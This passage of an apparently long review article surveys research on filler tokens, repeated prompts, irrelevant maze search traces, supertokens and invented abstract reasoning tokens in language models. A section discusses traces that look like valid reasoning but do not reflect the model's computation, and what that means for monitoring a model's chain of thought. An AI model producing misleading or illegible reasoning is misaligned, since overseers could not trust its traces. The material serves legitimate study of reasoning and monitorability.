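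*Let's Think Dot by Dot* left open how much a transformer could compute with blank tokens. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) answers this question for models with a fixed number of layers. If the number of blank tokens grows as a polynomial in the length of the input, these models can solve exactly the problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that a constant-depth circuit can solve if it may also use gates that take a majority vote. Theorists believe this class excludes composing a long series of permutations, one of the tasks on which written steps helped in Li and colleagues' experiments.

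*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) contrasts the "wider" computation that filler tokens such as dots allow with the deeper computation that written reasoning allows. The wider kind is faster because a model can process a thousand dots at once but has to write a thousand words one by one.

### Recent models that use filler without special training

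By late 2025, some large models benefited from filler that nobody had deliberately trained them to use. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested about 20 models on 907 mostly easy competition problems and a set of generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Each prompt began with ten solved examples and told the model to reply with the number alone. For the Claude models, Greenblatt also began the reply with the word "Answer:" to keep the model from reasoning in text first.

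Greenblatt filled the space between the question and the answer with either a count, such as "1 2 3 ..." up to 300, or extra copies of the question.

| Model (accuracy, %) | Competition, direct | Count to 300 | Question 5 times | Arithmetic, direct | Count to 100 | Question 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
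| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

For Opus 4.5, chance alone would produce gains this large less than once in a million trials. GPT-4 did not improve, which matches the earlier negative results. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the oldest model to show a measurable gain, though Greenblatt tested it only with repeated questions. The content of the filler made little difference to Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems, which was 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum" dummy text.

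A commenter suggested that the prompt's mention of "extra space to process the problem" might simply have encouraged the model to try harder. Greenblatt then told Opus 4.5 to expect filler but supplied none, and it scored 45.8%, about the same as its baseline without filler. With filler that the prompt didn't explain, it scored 50.4%, so the improvement evidently came from the tokens themselves.

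Filler helped much less than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens, about 45 points more than when it answered directly, while filler added only about 6 points. Counting as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, though repeating the question raised it to 68.3%.

Repeated questions, unlike dots, have content, although none of it is new. A language model processes text from left to right, so it has no access to the end of a question when it processes the beginning. If the question is repeated, the model has access to the whole question while it processes the second copy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tests this in Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off. Repeating the prompt improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and worsened none. With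 reasoning switched on, it made little or no difference. Part of the benefit of repetition may therefore come from better processing of the question, which dots cannot provide in the same way.

### What the model does at the filler positions

Two studies from 2026 extended these tests and looked inside open models. *Reading Between the Dots* covers DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 had gained almost nothing on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, so the benefit depends heavily on the task. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on a question it has already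 read.

The researchers then applied a "logit lens", which translates a model's internal state at a given layer into the tokens it most resembles. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

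To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers copied the internal state at the dots from one question (the donor) into another. On single-fact questions with 100 dots, the donor question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases.

The equations require several steps in a row, but few enough to fit within the model's 60 or so layers, so solving them is consistent with the limit on sequential computation. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered directly, but across more positions. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This comparison covers one task and rests on averaged images, but it fits the theory in that the dots gave the model more room for a calculation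 it could already attempt in a single pass.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested thirteen models using a count to 100 as filler. With the filler, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic, almost exactly matching Greenblatt's result, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the arithmetic right without any filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

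They also compared 17 kinds of filler, including lists of animals, digits of pi and Fibonacci numbers, and found that the best kind varied with the model and the task. On multiplication, the kinds that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no worked examples helped it most when the prompt included ten. Lists of words cut the accuracy of the larger Qwen3.5-397B from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones. Some effects of filler are therefore ordinary reactions to an unusual prompt.

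In one of their controls, on multiplication without worked examples, they blocked the filler positions from reading anything that came before them, including the question. Filler still improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy. The model cannot have been multiplying at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. A gain in accuracy alone therefore does not prove that filler positions hold results specific to a question, although the copying experiment in *Reading Between the Dots* shows that they can.

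### Search traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested steps that, unlike a row of dots, look like reasoning but have nothing to do with the problem. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. Before giving the path, they wrote out a search in the style of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes.

A* keeps an open list of cells to explore. Each cell's score is the number of steps taken to reach it plus an estimate of the steps remaining, which here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, closes it and adds its free neighbours to the list. Each action becomes one line in a written record of the search, called a trace. For example, the line "close 3 4 c7 c12" means that the algorithm closed the cell at column 3, row 4, which is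 7 steps from the start and an estimated 12 from the goal.

Because the algorithm's rules are exact, a program can check every line. The checker replays the trace and rejects it if a line is malformed, if the search enters a wall, or if it closes a cell not on the open list. It also rejects traces that never reach the goal or that lead to a different path from the model's answer. Valmeekam and colleagues scored the path separately and accepted any legal route, even if it was not the shortest.

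Each model had about 380 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from correct traces and correct paths. Another learned from the same mazes and paths, but each maze came with the trace of a different maze. A third learned from paths alone. Two more models repeated the first two conditions with another type of maze. Every model was tested on 1,000 mazes of each of five types: three with corridors and no loops, one with caves, and one with randomly placed walls on a grid.

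| Training mazes and steps (correct paths, %) | Wilson corridors | Kruskal corridors | Depth-first corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, path only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
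| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On familiar Wilson mazes, irrelevant traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than correct traces did. Among the models trained on random walls, the one trained with swapped traces did better on every type of maze, by more than 30 points on the familiar type and on caves. The checker rejected every trace written by the models trained with swapped traces. A second pair of random-wall models, with different starting weights, ranked the same way, but the gap on the familiar type was smaller, at 22 points.

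Further training with outcome-based reinforcement learning widened the gap between how often the models found correct paths and how often they wrote valid traces. The random-wall model with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on familiar mazes, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The swapped Wilson model reached 99.5% on familiar mazes, compared with 89.6% for its counterpart with correct traces, but still never wrote a valid trace.

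Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. When they swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2025), by some of the same researchers, likewise suggests that the model may just need a regular pattern to fit.

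Another possible explanation for the swapped models' lead is that they depend less on the trace. They had to learn to work from the maze itself, so a bad trace could do them less harm. A model that has learned to take its path from the trace will fail if the trace breaks down. About a third of the traces from the models trained on correct traces contained a malformed line, compared with 10% and 4% for the two swapped models.

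The experiment also lacks a comparison with dots. Maze traces give the model thousands of extra token positions. Training a model with equally long rows of dots would show whether those positions are enough or whether text that resembles a search adds something. The result is also harder to interpret because the model writes out the path move by move, so each move can build on the one before even when the trace is irrelevant.

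### How far the maze result carries

Irrelevant traces helped in the maze study but not when Puduppully and colleagues ran the same swap on their synthetic word problems. There, small models did slightly worse with swapped steps than with no steps. On problems of familiar length, a model that gave only answers scored 87.6%, about six points more than the one with swapped steps. On the longest problems within the training range, the answer-only model scored 24.7%, the model with swapped steps 19.9%, and the model with correct steps 98.8%. The answer to these problems is a single number, so a model without useful steps has to do the whole calculation internally.

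Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a large pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search written in English sentences. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models. The model solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes before fine-tuning and 98.0% after training with swapped traces. It solved 99.7% after training on paths alone, so the traces cannot explain the improvement. On depth-first mazes, which it had not trained on, it scored 78.2% with paths alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. On caves, it scored 38.1% with swapped traces, the lowest of the three, and 61.5% with paths alone.

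The small models therefore show that a transformer can learn to produce a convincing but irrelevant derivation before a correct answer, and that such derivations can coincide with a large gain in performance. The evidence from the pretrained model suggests that irrelevant traces did little harm on familiar mazes, but not that they helped. Neither study shows that large reasoning models, which are first trained on human text, produce irrelevant derivations on their own.

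### Empty steps and misleading steps

A row of dots doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, so it is obviously uninformative but cannot be unfaithful. Someone with access to the model's internal states can learn more. In *Reading Between the Dots*, a second language model examined lists of tokens from the logit lens and correctly named the intermediate results in 82–94% of cases, without seeing the question. Those results were single numbers or names, and the method may not work for something like a plan or an intention.

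A swapped maze trace is worse for a reader because it looks like a record of a search, and someone who read only the trace would reasonably conclude that the model had searched its way to the goal. At least nine in ten of the swapped models' traces were well formed. The checker rejected them because they began in the wrong place or ran into a wall, which a reader can see only by comparing the trace with the maze. Pfau and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that intermediate tokens could be "at worst misleading", by describing reasoning unrelated to the real computation.

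Even a model trained on correct steps can reach correct answers through invalid ones. On the hardest word problems, 31.6% of the correct answers from Puduppully and colleagues' cleanly trained model came with an invalid derivation. Just over half of those derivations had no error in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which could be detected only by comparing the derivation with the problem. Trace length can also be misleading. On familiar mazes, the length of the Wilson model's traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the amount of work A* needed, but on mazes with random walls the correlation was 0.02.

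Valmeekam and colleagues infer that people should check a model's answers independently and not rely on its steps for safety monitoring. Puduppully and colleagues conclude more narrowly that monitoring may still be useful, but that its reliability on familiar tasks may not carry over to harder ones. The limit on sequential computation supports the narrower view, because a model's steps can be irrelevant only if it can find the answer without them.

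## Single tokens for phrases that models repeat

A supertoken is a single token that stands for a fixed phrase of several ordinary tokens. It lets a model write the same content in fewer positions, whereas a row of dots adds positions without adding content. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) added 250 supertokens to the vocabulary of each of three reasoning models. Unlike Chain of Draft, which drops words permanently, every supertoken has one exact expansion, so software can restore the full text and a reader never has to see the shorthand.

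### Finding the phrases

Reasoning models repeatedly write phrases such as "let us verify", "Wait, hold on" and "Let me try" between equations. Zhao and colleagues call these phrases structural, and call the numbers, variables and intermediate results organic.

Zhao and colleagues found the phrases with byte pair encoding, the procedure that builds most tokenisers. It repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. "Let" and "'s" become "Let's", and a later round joins "Let's" and "check". Ordinary tokenisers don't merge across the spaces between words, but Zhao and colleagues dropped that restriction, following *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025). They ran the procedure separately on each model's reasoning, and counted a phrase at most ten times per sample so that a few very repetitive traces could not dominate.

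Without a filter, the procedure mostly finds pairs such as "is the" and "of the", which are common in any English text. A filter therefore kept only four kinds of merge: phrases that begin with a capital letter, phrases that begin with a comma, punctuation followed by a line break, and a space followed by a single digit. With 1,000 merges, the filter reduced the possible saving from about 28% to about 10%.

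Zhao and colleagues kept the 250 most frequent merges that passed the filter. A longer list brings diminishing returns, since 250 merges already shortened a sample of existing traces by 7.6%. A longer list and a looser filter gave QwQ-32B, one of the three models, 561 new tokens. Its traces became 8.5% shorter instead of 7.5%, but its average accuracy was 0.8 points lower. With no filter, the model wrote 25% more early in training and its accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. It could now write a digit and its space as either one token or two, and never used one form consistently.

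Zhao and colleagues place 124 of the 250 in a group made up mostly of short connectives, such as ", so" and ", which is". Another 36 are single digits or one-letter variables. Only 16 mark backtracking, and 12 mark verification.

### Teaching a model to write them

A model represents each token in its vocabulary as a vector of numbers, called an embedding. Zhao and colleagues started each supertoken, such as "let us verify", at the average of the embeddings the model had already learned for its parts. An abstract token, by contrast, starts with no assigned meaning.

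They then replaced the phrases in about 114,000 worked examples with supertokens and fine-tuned the models on the result. When they trained only the new tokens' embeddings, QwQ-32B used the supertokens, but its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 80.6% to 71.4%. LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone, preserved accuracy but did not shorten the traces. Training the new embeddings along with the first three layers and the last one worked.

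The LoRA model's traces on MATH-500 stayed the same length in tokens even though 10.6% of those tokens were supertokens. Each supertoken replaces at least two ordinary tokens, so the model had learned the abbreviations but was writing at least a tenth more text.

### How much a change of encoding can save

Zhao and colleagues use conditional entropy to explain why a repeated phrase could be a single token. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token given everything before it. If the model gives each possible next token v a probability p(v), the entropy in bits is −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v). Two equally likely continuations give 1 bit, while two with probabilities of 99% and 1% give about 0.08 bits. After "on the other", the word "hand" is close to certain, so generating it as a separate token takes a full pass through the model and adds almost no information.

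In 10,000 traces from QwQ-32B, entropy averaged 1.27 bits for tokens outside the merged phrases and 1.03 bits for tokens that continued a phrase, a fairly small difference. For the longest phrases, of 16 tokens or more, entropy was 79% below the outside average, but three-token phrases were no more predictable than other text.

From these figures Zhao and colleagues derive a ceiling on compression:

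Δ = ρ × (1 − h / log₂|V|)

Here ρ is the share of positions inside merged phrases, 15.2%, and h is the average entropy at those positions. If every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, the entropy would be log₂|V|, about 17.2 bits. The ratio h/log₂|V| is about 0.06, which gives a ceiling of 14.3%.

This ceiling is too high, because a merged phrase still takes up one token. Suppose 1,520 tokens of a 10,000-token trace are inside phrases. If phrases average three tokens, about 507 supertokens replace those 1,520 tokens, which shortens the trace by 1,013 tokens, or about 10%. Zhao and colleagues' counts imply an even shorter average of 2.2 tokens per phrase, since about 7.0% of positions open a phrase and 8.2% continue one. Merging removes only the continuations, so it would shorten traces by about 8%, close to the 7.6% they measured by re-encoding existing traces.

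The entropy term hardly affects the result, because almost any text looks predictable compared with 17.2 bits. By the same formula, the tokens outside the phrases would also be about 93% compressible.

### Fifteen comparisons

The three models were QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Zhao and colleagues ran each one five times on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the change in the number of tokens, calculated from their counts, and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

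| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −6.5%; +0.2 | −6.5%; −1.0 | −17.0%; +3.5 |
| AIME 2025 | −10.6%; +3.5 | −5.0%; +0.1 | −17.1%; −1.1 |
| MATH-500 | −5.8%; −0.1 (equivalent) | −11.6%; +1.1 (equivalent) | −5.9%; −3.3 (loss) |
| Minerva | +1.8%; −0.5 | −0.7%; −0.4 | −3.5%; −0.2 |
| OlympiadBench | −3.4%; +0.7 (equivalent) | −7.0%; +1.5 | 0.0%; −1.5 |

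The reported average of 8.1% comes from comparing mean lengths, so the long AIME traces have the most weight. The unweighted average of the 15 percentages is about 6.6%.

Fine-tuning alone can shorten a model's output, so as a control, Zhao and colleagues gave models the same training on the same examples without the new tokens. These models' traces shrank by only 0.47%, so the supertokens account for nearly all of the shortening. Few of the prompting studies showed this for their notations.

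Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models express the same reasoning in fewer tokens. The averages fit this conclusion, but some individual results do not. On OlympiadBench, 11.4% of the DeepSeek model's tokens were supertokens, but its traces had no fewer tokens than before, so it must have written at least 11% more text. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's token count fell by more than expected from re-encoding alone, so it probably wrote less text.

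### Why "inconclusive" is not "no loss"

Zhao and colleagues first reported that none of the accuracy changes was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that accuracy was preserved, because a small or noisy experiment usually misses a real loss. They later applied a stricter test, which required evidence that any change was small. For each comparison, they calculated a 90% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true change) and called the result equivalent only if the whole interval lay within two points of zero.

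Three of the 15 comparisons passed, 11 were inconclusive, and one showed a real loss. In that one, the DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 fell from 78.1% to 74.8%, with an interval for the change of −5.4 to −1.2 points. Zhao and colleagues have not established the cause.

The DeepSeek model's result on AIME 2025 was inconclusive. The measured change was −1.1 points, but the interval runs from −11.2 to +9.0, so the data are compatible with either a serious loss or a large gain. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, more than the two-point margin. Repeating the same 30 problems five times does little to reduce the uncertainty.

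There is also no good evidence of a gain. The interval for Qwen3-30B-A3B's improvement on MATH-500 is 0.2 to 2.0 points, which excludes zero, but one or two of 15 such intervals would do so by chance. Multi-word tokens may help when a model is pretrained with them. Liu and colleagues found that such models did better on a large set of tasks than models with an ordinary tokeniser.

Supertokens come close to isolating the effect of a change in encoding, because the wording stays readable and the training is matched. The result is a small saving in tokens with no reliable improvement in accuracy. The experiment is also relevant to the idea that extra token positions help a model regardless of what fills them, because supertokens remove some of the positions where a model writes predictable phrase endings. In three of the four comparisons with a clear result, models did about as well without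 those positions, and in the fourth they did worse.

### What a reader gets

Supertokens expand into ordinary text, so the trace should stay legible. Zhao and colleagues argue that they also make a trace easier to survey, because many of them mark a recognisable step in the reasoning. They sorted the 250 supertokens into nine categories by keyword and compared correct and incorrect solutions. A reference back to the problem was followed by a change of strategy 3.0 times as often in correct solutions as in incorrect ones, and by hedging 2.1 times as often in incorrect solutions as in correct ones.

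Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword search of an ordinary trace would find much the same patterns, and they have not tested whether the patterns predict errors in new traces. Expanding the tokens also recovers only the model's wording. If the model used to write "let's check" without checking anything, it can use the single token the same way. The study did not test whether the traces faithfully reflect the model's reasoning.

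### Deleting words instead

Methods that delete part of the reasoning save far more tokens. The best known is *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025). A small classifier scores each token's importance in a trace, a program removes the lowest-scoring tokens, and the model trains on what remains. A pruned step about two people's ages reads "Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost less than 0.4 points on GSM8K while its traces shrank from 313 tokens to 181.

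Zhao and colleagues compared their 8.1% with this method and several others. *ConMax* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that condenses traces, then fine-tuned other models on the condensed traces. *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained a pruner that keeps formulas whole. *CtrlCoT* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combined rewriting with pruning.

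| Method | Test | Fewer tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supertokens (Zhao and colleagues) | Three models, five benchmarks | 8.1% | 3 equivalent, 11 inconclusive, 1 loss |
| TokenSkip | Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | about 40% | down by less than 0.4 points |
| ConMax | Qwen2.5-7B, five benchmarks | 43% | 54.2% → 53.5% |
| CtrlCoT, strongest setting | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 61% | 71.2% → 58.0% |
| Extra-CoT (Tang and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | over 73% | up by 0.6 points |

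The CtrlCoT row differs from the one in Zhao and colleagues' table, which lists 31% fewer tokens and a gain of 7.6 points relative to TokenSkip. Compared with the original model, CtrlCoT's token reduction was twice as large, but it lost 13 points.

Zhao and colleagues note that methods of this kind lose accuracy on harder benchmarks. TokenSkip also works less well on long traces than on the traces of a few hundred tokens used in its original tests. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking*, applied it to R1's traces, which run to thousands of tokens, and trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the results. With about 70% of the tokens kept, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 78.2% on MATH-500 and from 40% to 16.7% on AIME 2024. The model's output also got longer, from 5,012 tokens to 6,566 on MATH-500. On hard problems it tended to repeat phrases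 until it reached the length limit, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that the pruning had removed the words that lead a model to stop. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right*, saw a similar failure in Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy on AIME fell from 27.6% to 5.8% while its output got no shorter.

Length is only part of the explanation. In Fan and colleagues' tests, TokenSkip lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by about 21 points, although the original traces averaged only 575 tokens. Which tokens are removed also matters. Yuan and colleagues built their own pruner, which favours tokens that become easier to predict once the answer is known. When it removed about 13% of the tokens from the training traces, accuracy on MATH-500 was 91.6%, compared with 90.2% from full traces, and the output was 6% shorter. When it removed about 42%, accuracy fell to 75.6% and the output was 59% shorter.

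## An invented vocabulary learned in training

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) of IBM describe a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought. They added 64 new tokens with no assigned meaning to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to write a short string of them instead of reasoning in prose. Unlike supertokens, the new tokens don't replace particular phrases, so software can't expand them back into text. On MATH-500, the model scored within two points of ordinary written reasoning while writing less than a tenth as many tokens.

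The 64 tokens are named A to Z, then AA, AB and so on. An opening marker follows the question, and from there a program lets the model choose only among these tokens and a closing marker. If the string reaches 128 tokens, the program closes it. The model then writes its answer in ordinary text. In one example, about a car's return journey, ordinary reasoning takes eight numbered steps to set up and solve an equation. The abstract version has 13 tokens, beginning "C AE F A BB", and both reach the answer of 120 km.

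### Training the model to use the tokens

Let x be the question, z a string of abstract tokens and y the correct answer. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the correct answer over every string the model might write:

log π(y | x) = log Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Here π is the probability the model assigns, and the sum runs over all possible strings z. There are about 10²³¹ of them, too many to compute the sum exactly, so Ramji and colleagues approximate it in stages.

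Each new token starts with a random embedding, so at first it is useless to the model. The warm-up therefore uses examples that include written reasoning. Each example has four parts in a fixed order: the question, a written solution c, a string of abstract tokens, and the answer. An attention rule determines which earlier parts each position can attend to.

| Position | Question | Written solution | Abstract tokens | Answer |
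|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the abstract string | yes | yes | earlier ones | no |
| In the answer | yes | no | yes | earlier tokens |

Suppose the written solution to the egg problem contains the number 36. When the model learns to predict the answer, 31, it cannot attend directly to the 36. But the abstract positions can, so the model's internal states at those positions may hold the number, and the model can attend to those states when it predicts the answer. The rule therefore encourages the model to pass useful results through the abstract positions.

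In notation, A(i, j) is 1 if position i may read position j, and 0 if not. For a position i in the answer, A(i, j) = 0 whenever j is in c, and A(i, j) = 1 whenever j is in x, in z or earlier in y. Training minimises

L = −Σ log π(sⱼ | earlier tokens that A allows)

where sⱼ is the token at position j. The sum covers the abstract tokens and the answer, so the model gets no practice at writing the solution in prose.

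In the first round, a program inserts a random number of abstract tokens for each step of the written solution, up to half the step's length, and picks each one uniformly at random. The choice of tokens therefore carries no information about the solution, and only the model's internal states can carry that information. In later rounds, the model reads the written solution and then chooses the tokens itself.

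In the next stage, the model writes a string from the question, without the written solution. It then trains on the question, its own string and the correct answer. Ramji and colleagues alternated these two stages three times, using 600,000 examples.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model makes several attempts at each question, and another language model grades each attempt from 0 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and clarity. An attempt's advantage is its grade minus the average for the group of attempts, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts graded 8, 6, 6 and 4 would have advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a penalty for moving too far from the warmed-up model. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage,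 whether or not it contributed to the answer.

### Results on five benchmarks

Ramji and colleagues compared the method with several others on Qwen3-8B. They switched off the model's "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering, so the results don't show how abstract tokens compare with its strongest written reasoning. The untrained model still wrote out steps, so it used 1,205 tokens on MATH-500.

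The AlpacaEval benchmark consists of open-ended instructions, and a language model judges how often the responses beat those of a reference model. HotpotQA's questions require linking facts, and its score measures the word overlap between the response and the correct answer. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. Stepwise internalisation, one of the rival methods, starts with written reasoning and gradually removes it during training until the model answers without it.

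| Qwen3-8B: score (average tokens) | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | HotpotQA | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 82.4 (1,205) | 52.4 (322) | 51.1 (527) | 44.9 (767) | 23.3 (3,981) |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 (142) | 46.7 (212) | 49.0 (173) | – | – |
| Stepwise internalisation | 88.6 (169) | 55.3 (245) | 52.7 (136) | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 85.8 (394) | 54.9 (298) | 51.3 (331) | 39.4 (499) | 18.9 (2,745) |
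| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | 89.8 (1,522) | 57.0 (460) | 54.8 (679) | 45.5 (1,106) | 23.3 (4,627) |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 92.6 (1,671) | 58.4 (496) | 58.1 (735) | 51.5 (1,382) | 25.6 (9,343) |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 (118) | 50.4 (229) | 49.0 (149) | 41.9 (142) | 18.9 (2,849) |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 (173) | 55.9 (251) | 53.7 (174) | 44.4 (168) | 20.0 (2,195) |
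| Abstract tokens, both stages | 90.8 (144) | 60.8 (225) | 58.8 (171) | 50.5 (174) | 24.4 (3,438) |

After both stages of training, the model scored higher with abstract tokens than with written reasoning on AlpacaEval (by 2.4 points) and HotpotQA (by 0.7), but lower on MATH-500 (by 1.8), GPQA-Diamond (by 1.0) and AIME (by 1.2). When trained without the warm-up, it scored lower with abstract tokens than the untrained model did on every benchmark.

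Most of these differences are too small to interpret. The gap is nine problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and two questions out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond. The AIME scores are consistent with three attempts at each of 30 problems, in which case written reasoning's lead would be one answer out of 90. Ramji and colleagues give no margins of error, and their HotpotQA scores for the fully trained model vary by 0.9 points between tests, from 57.9 to 58.8, which is more than its lead. The AlpacaEval result looks more reliable, because abstract tokens also led on that benchmark in the three other models tested, by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

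The saving in tokens is much clearer. The paper's headline figure of "11.6× fewer reasoning tokens" is the ratio of 1,671 tokens to 144, and both counts include the answer as well as the reasoning. The same ratio is 7.9 on GPQA-Diamond, 4.3 on HotpotQA, 2.7 on AIME and 2.2 on AlpacaEval.

On AIME the model averaged 3,438 tokens. Its abstract string can't exceed 128, so at least 96% of its output was ordinary text. It evidently worked through these problems in prose after writing its symbols, so the AIME score isn't evidence that a model can solve hard problems in abstract tokens. On MATH-500 the model had little room for prose working, but some of the sample answers include a line or two of it.

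### Where the savings come from

Extra positions alone do not seem to explain the results. Pause tokens did worse than the untrained model, but that comparison is uneven because Ramji and colleagues mention no reinforcement learning for them. Their tests of vocabulary size are a better control. They repeated the training with vocabularies of 1 to 512 abstract tokens. With a vocabulary of one, every string repeats the same token, like a row of dots. Scores on MATH-500, AlpacaEval and HotpotQA rose as the vocabulary grew, then levelled off or slipped, so having different tokens to choose from helped. The researchers chose a vocabulary of 64 based on these same benchmarks, which gives the method a slight advantage in the table.

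The abstract tokens compare less favourably with stepwise internalisation, which scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens and no invented vocabulary. That was slightly better than the abstract tokens after their warm-up. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores of the abstract tokens and written reasoning by 2.8 points each. Stepwise internalisation received no reinforcement learning, but the same gain would have taken it to 91.4%, ahead of the finished Abstract Chain-of-Thought. On HotpotQA and AlpacaEval, the warmed-up abstract tokens were ahead by a point or less. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training a model to manage without written steps, whatever it writes in their place.

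Training also gave the model that reasoned in prose no incentive to be brief, and reinforcement learning made its output longer on all five benchmarks. A small independent experiment on Qwen3-8B, Off-Policy's *Reimagining Chain-of-Thought*, suggests how much such an incentive could matter. It trained the model to reason in two symbolic notations, State Machine and Cipher. In State Machine, a problem about selling 48 clips in April and half as many in May becomes "S0[48] → S1[÷2=24] → S2[48⊕24=72]". Cipher uses Greek letters. Reinforcement learning then rewarded short, correct reasoning, and a control that reasoned in ordinary text received the same training. The experiment used GSM8K and DROP, a set of questions about written passages.

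| Form of reasoning: score (tokens) | GSM8K, fine-tuned | GSM8K, after reinforcement learning | DROP, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 90.9 (124) | 90.2 (57) | 72.8 (55) |
| State Machine | 86.7 (62) | 87.1 (57) | 71.2 (46) |
| Cipher | 83.2 (58) | 84.1 (44) | 72.1 (32) |

On GSM8K, ordinary text became as short as State Machine and stayed three points more accurate, with margins of error of about one point. Cipher did better on DROP, where it used about 40% fewer tokens than ordinary text for a nearly equal score. The experiment covers only two fairly easy benchmarks, and a larger model translated the training examples into symbols, so translation mistakes may have lowered accuracy. But the experiment includes the control that the IBM study lacks. By the end, the "ordinary" text was itself shorthand, with one whole solution reading "20+10=30, 30*3=90".

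### Shuffling and shortening the string

To test whether the order of the abstract tokens matters, Ramji and colleagues shuffled the model's string of tokens before having the model answer. They also shuffled the lines of written reasoning. In a separate test, they cut the reasoning off after 32 tokens.

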